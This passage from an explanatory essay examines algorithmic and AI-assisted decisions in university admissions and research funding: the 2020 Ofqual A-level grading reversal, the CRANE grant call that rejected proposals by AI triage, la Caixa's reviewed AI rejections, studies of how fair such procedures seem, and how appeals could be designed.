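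Federal officials are also examining admissions results. Harmeet Dhillon, who announced in November 2026 that she was resigning as head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, said she had opened over 100 investigations of universities. Dozens of universities now send the department data every quarter, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026). The division has traditionally had statisticians analyse the data and is exploring the use of AI. On 2 November a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit seeking Harvard's admissions records because the government had not met procedural requirements, so the dismissal does not settle whether the government could obtain them by following the right procedure.

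A log of overrides would make such an investigation easier. In the earlier example, it would show that group A received favourable overrides at twice group B's rate. If a university kept no log to avoid producing such evidence, investigators could still compare who got in, and the university could not show that, for instance, most of the difference came from its promise to rural schools.

### What people consider fair

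A procedure can be lawful and still seem unfair to the people it selects. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to judge procedures for school admissions, police searches and refugee placement. In the admissions case, a school board had to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating. Each participant read about one way of dividing the work between people and an algorithm in all three settings and rated it from 1 to 7.

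| Procedure | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person analyses every case and also sees the algorithm's prediction | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person can decide, but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

These averages combine the three settings, which showed a similar pattern. People rated every procedure above the midpoint of 4, so on average they did not consider even the algorithm alone unfair. The rating rose by 0.20 points when a person had discretion but seldom analysed the case, and by another 0.36 when that person analysed every case. People seem to care more about whether someone studies the case than about whether someone can change the result.

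This creates a problem for a university that wants to save time by reading only the 88 files near the cut-off. Reading the rest would rarely change a decision, but applicants may still value having their files read.

Participants preferred combining a person's analysis with the algorithm's, in large part because they expected the combination to be the most accurate procedure. But most of the bail judges who had both did worse than the algorithm alone. A university that advertises human review as a safeguard may therefore be encouraging a belief that its own data would contradict. Better information about accuracy might not remove the objection to letting the algorithm decide alone, however, because people still disliked this after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for perceived accuracy.

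The participants were online workers, 63% of them men, and none had a place at stake. Students may see things differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2020 survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee.

### Applicants who drop out of the process

Applicants' views of a selection procedure can affect its accuracy, because some applicants will withdraw. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this, run from Monash University in Australia. The researchers advertised real jobs in programming, web design and content creation in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly invited each applicant to record answers to interview questions, have a live online interview, or continue without an interview.

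Without an interview, about 85% of applicants continued. A live interview lowered this share by 17 percentage points, and a recorded one lowered it by 45. Recorded interviews also deterred the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, those asked about recorded interviews considered them less fair and expected more competition.

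The drop is for all recorded interviews together, whether AI or people were to score them, so it does not show that applicants were avoiding AI. The figure for live interviews is also rough because that group had only 94 people.

Losing applicants on this scale would be expensive. Suppose the university's 1,000 applicants fell by 53% to 470, and those who left were no better than those who stayed. The average score of the top 100 would fall from 1.755 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.365. At a validity of .50, the class would lose

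0.50 × (1.755 − 1.365) × 0.6 = 0.12 grade points

That is slightly more than the earlier estimate of what the university would lose by using judgement instead of a formula. The university would lose more if the strongest applicants were the most likely to leave.

In the same study, recruiters and a commercial AI tool assessed the same 1,019 interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores of applicants' employment and seniority a year later. Shortlists based on the AI's scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a recruiter's view of the first answer tended to influence the scores for later ones.

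Doubling validity could outweigh the loss of applicants. If validity rose from .25 to .50 while the pool fell by 53%, the average outcome of those selected would rise from 0.44 to 0.68 standard deviations above the mean. But an employer might avoid much of the loss by holding live interviews, which put off far fewer people, and having AI score the recordings. The AI's success also weakens the assumption that only a human interviewer can pick up what a form leaves out, although later employment is not the same as performance in the job an applicant sought.

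### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-level exams, whose results decide most university places. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, kept the rankings but adjusted the grades. In larger classes, its model based the mix of grades mainly on the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment. The best student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade could therefore miss it, whatever grade the teacher submitted.

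On results day, 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed and 2.2% were higher. The model relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common at private schools. The share of A and A* grades, the two highest, rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year at private schools, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual withdrew the adjustment. Students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. The share of A and A* grades rose from 27.6% to 38.1%, compared with 25.2% in 2019.

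The reversal probably did not make the grades more accurate overall. A rise of 12.9 points in one year is hard to explain by better students, and teachers had strong reasons to grade generously. Nobody can measure the error exactly, because the students never sat the exams. Ofqual's model kept the national results plausible, but Ofqual could not use it to justify a grade to an individual student, because the grade depended partly on how other people at the same school had done in earlier years.

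Ofqual left students with almost no way to challenge their own grades. Schools could appeal on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data, but students could not. Shortly before results day, the government promised that good mock exam results could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for such appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

Appeals could not have fixed the system, because Ofqual had lowered about 280,000 grades, and reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would have taken 70,000 hours. An appeal system can correct occasional errors in a rule that people broadly accept. If people reject the rule itself, the institution has to settle the dispute before applying it, for instance by publishing the formula and inviting objections.

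### A funding call that rejected half by AI

A smaller dispute in 2026 concerned grants for cyber security research. CRANE, a network led by Oxford's computer science department, issued the call for proposals. The network has £6 million of public money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency (CRANE, *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK’s cyber security research ecosystem*). About £580,000 was available for pilot projects, at up to £50,000 each.

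CRANE (2026) told applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. The document set out no way to appeal. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before a person saw them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE agreed to review all applications again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

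CRANE's promise about the panel did little for applicants whose proposals never reached it. Nobody could override the AI's rejections, because reviewers didn't open the rejected proposals. Most applicants would probably have read "initial assessment" as a first opinion, not a final rejection. The wording also clashed with the position of UKRI, which funds the network. That same month, UKRI (2026) announced changes to grant assessment and promised to keep expert human judgement central to every decision.

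The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona has used AI to reject grant proposals, with human reviewers checking the rejections. In one round, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, its algorithms marked 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as having little chance of funding. Two reviewers reinstated 46 of them and the other 76 were rejected. The 638 proposals still under consideration, including the 46 reinstated, went to specialists, and 34 won funding.

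The reviewers overrode 38% of the AI's rejections, which shows that they did not simply approve them, but not that they were right. If the 46 reinstated proposals were as good as the rest of the 638, two or three of them would have won funding. If many more had won, that would suggest that the reviewers had spotted good proposals, but if none had, it could easily be chance. Even with these results, there would be no outcomes to compare for the 76 proposals that stayed rejected.

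UKRI plans to start more cautiously. Its *Improving the funding service* describes a trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made, so no applicant can lose a grant because of it. The trial can show whether AI would have rejected many proposals that won funding, but not whether AI or the panels picked better research.

Institutions may meet less resistance if they automate offers but not rejections. iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process* reports that the Australian university's project could lead to automated offers. A university with room for everyone who qualifies could send those offers at once and have people read the remaining files. If places are limited, however, each automatic offer leaves one fewer for applicants whose files have not yet been read.

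### Appeals started by applicants

Applicant 104 can get a place through either an override or an appeal. A reviewer makes an override, usually before the university announces its decision, and the applicant may never hear of it. An appeal comes from the applicant, usually after a rejection. The British and Californian rules emphasize this kind of challenge more than overrides.

Appeals can find mistakes that reviewers miss. If a clerk's error ranks an excellent applicant 700th, a reviewer who reads only the files near the cut-off will never see the applicant's file, but the applicant knows their own marks and can appeal. The university can catch many such errors earlier by showing all applicants the data it holds on them and allowing a week for corrections before it calculates the scores.

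An applicant also needs to know what to challenge. In a February 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with significant effects.

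A simple formula makes a decision easy to explain. The university can tell applicant 104 that the score was 1.10, that the last successful applicant had 1.12, and that a test result 0.06 standard deviations higher would have been enough. An override is harder to explain to the person it displaces. If applicant 104 gets in because of a bereavement, the university cannot tell applicant 100 about it, because it is private. The university can only say that the place went to someone under its published rule on disrupted schooling, and let applicant 100 request a check that staff applied the rule correctly.

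The grounds for appeal should be narrower than a request for another look. Suppose 90 of the 900 rejected applicants appeal, and a reviewer rereads their files with the same skill as in the earlier example, where the reviewer's error was twice as large as the private information. The most impressive of the 90 will typically seem about 0.55 points better than predicted, just because there are so many files. Only a fifth of that, 0.11 points, is likely to be real. That would justify admitting an applicant ranked in about the top 180, but not one ranked lower.

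Appeals based on facts avoid most of this problem, because no reviewer has to form a general impression of someone who has just complained about being rejected. The applicant points to a wrong mark or documents a disruption, the university corrects the data, and the formula produces a new score. If that score passes the cut-off, the applicant gets in.

Appeals are also biased, because they come only from rejected applicants who know how to object. Schools that send many students to university may coach them to appeal, while other applicants with equally good grounds accept the rejection. An admissions office can include a short appeal form with every rejection and compare appeal and success rates between groups, as it would for overrides.

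The university also needs a place for anyone whose appeal succeeds. It could make 97 offers at first and hold back three until the deadline for appeals. If no appeal succeeds, the three places go to applicants 98, 99 and 100, who will have waited a few weeks. If applicant 104 qualifies after a score correction, they take the place that would have gone to applicant 100, who had not yet received an offer.
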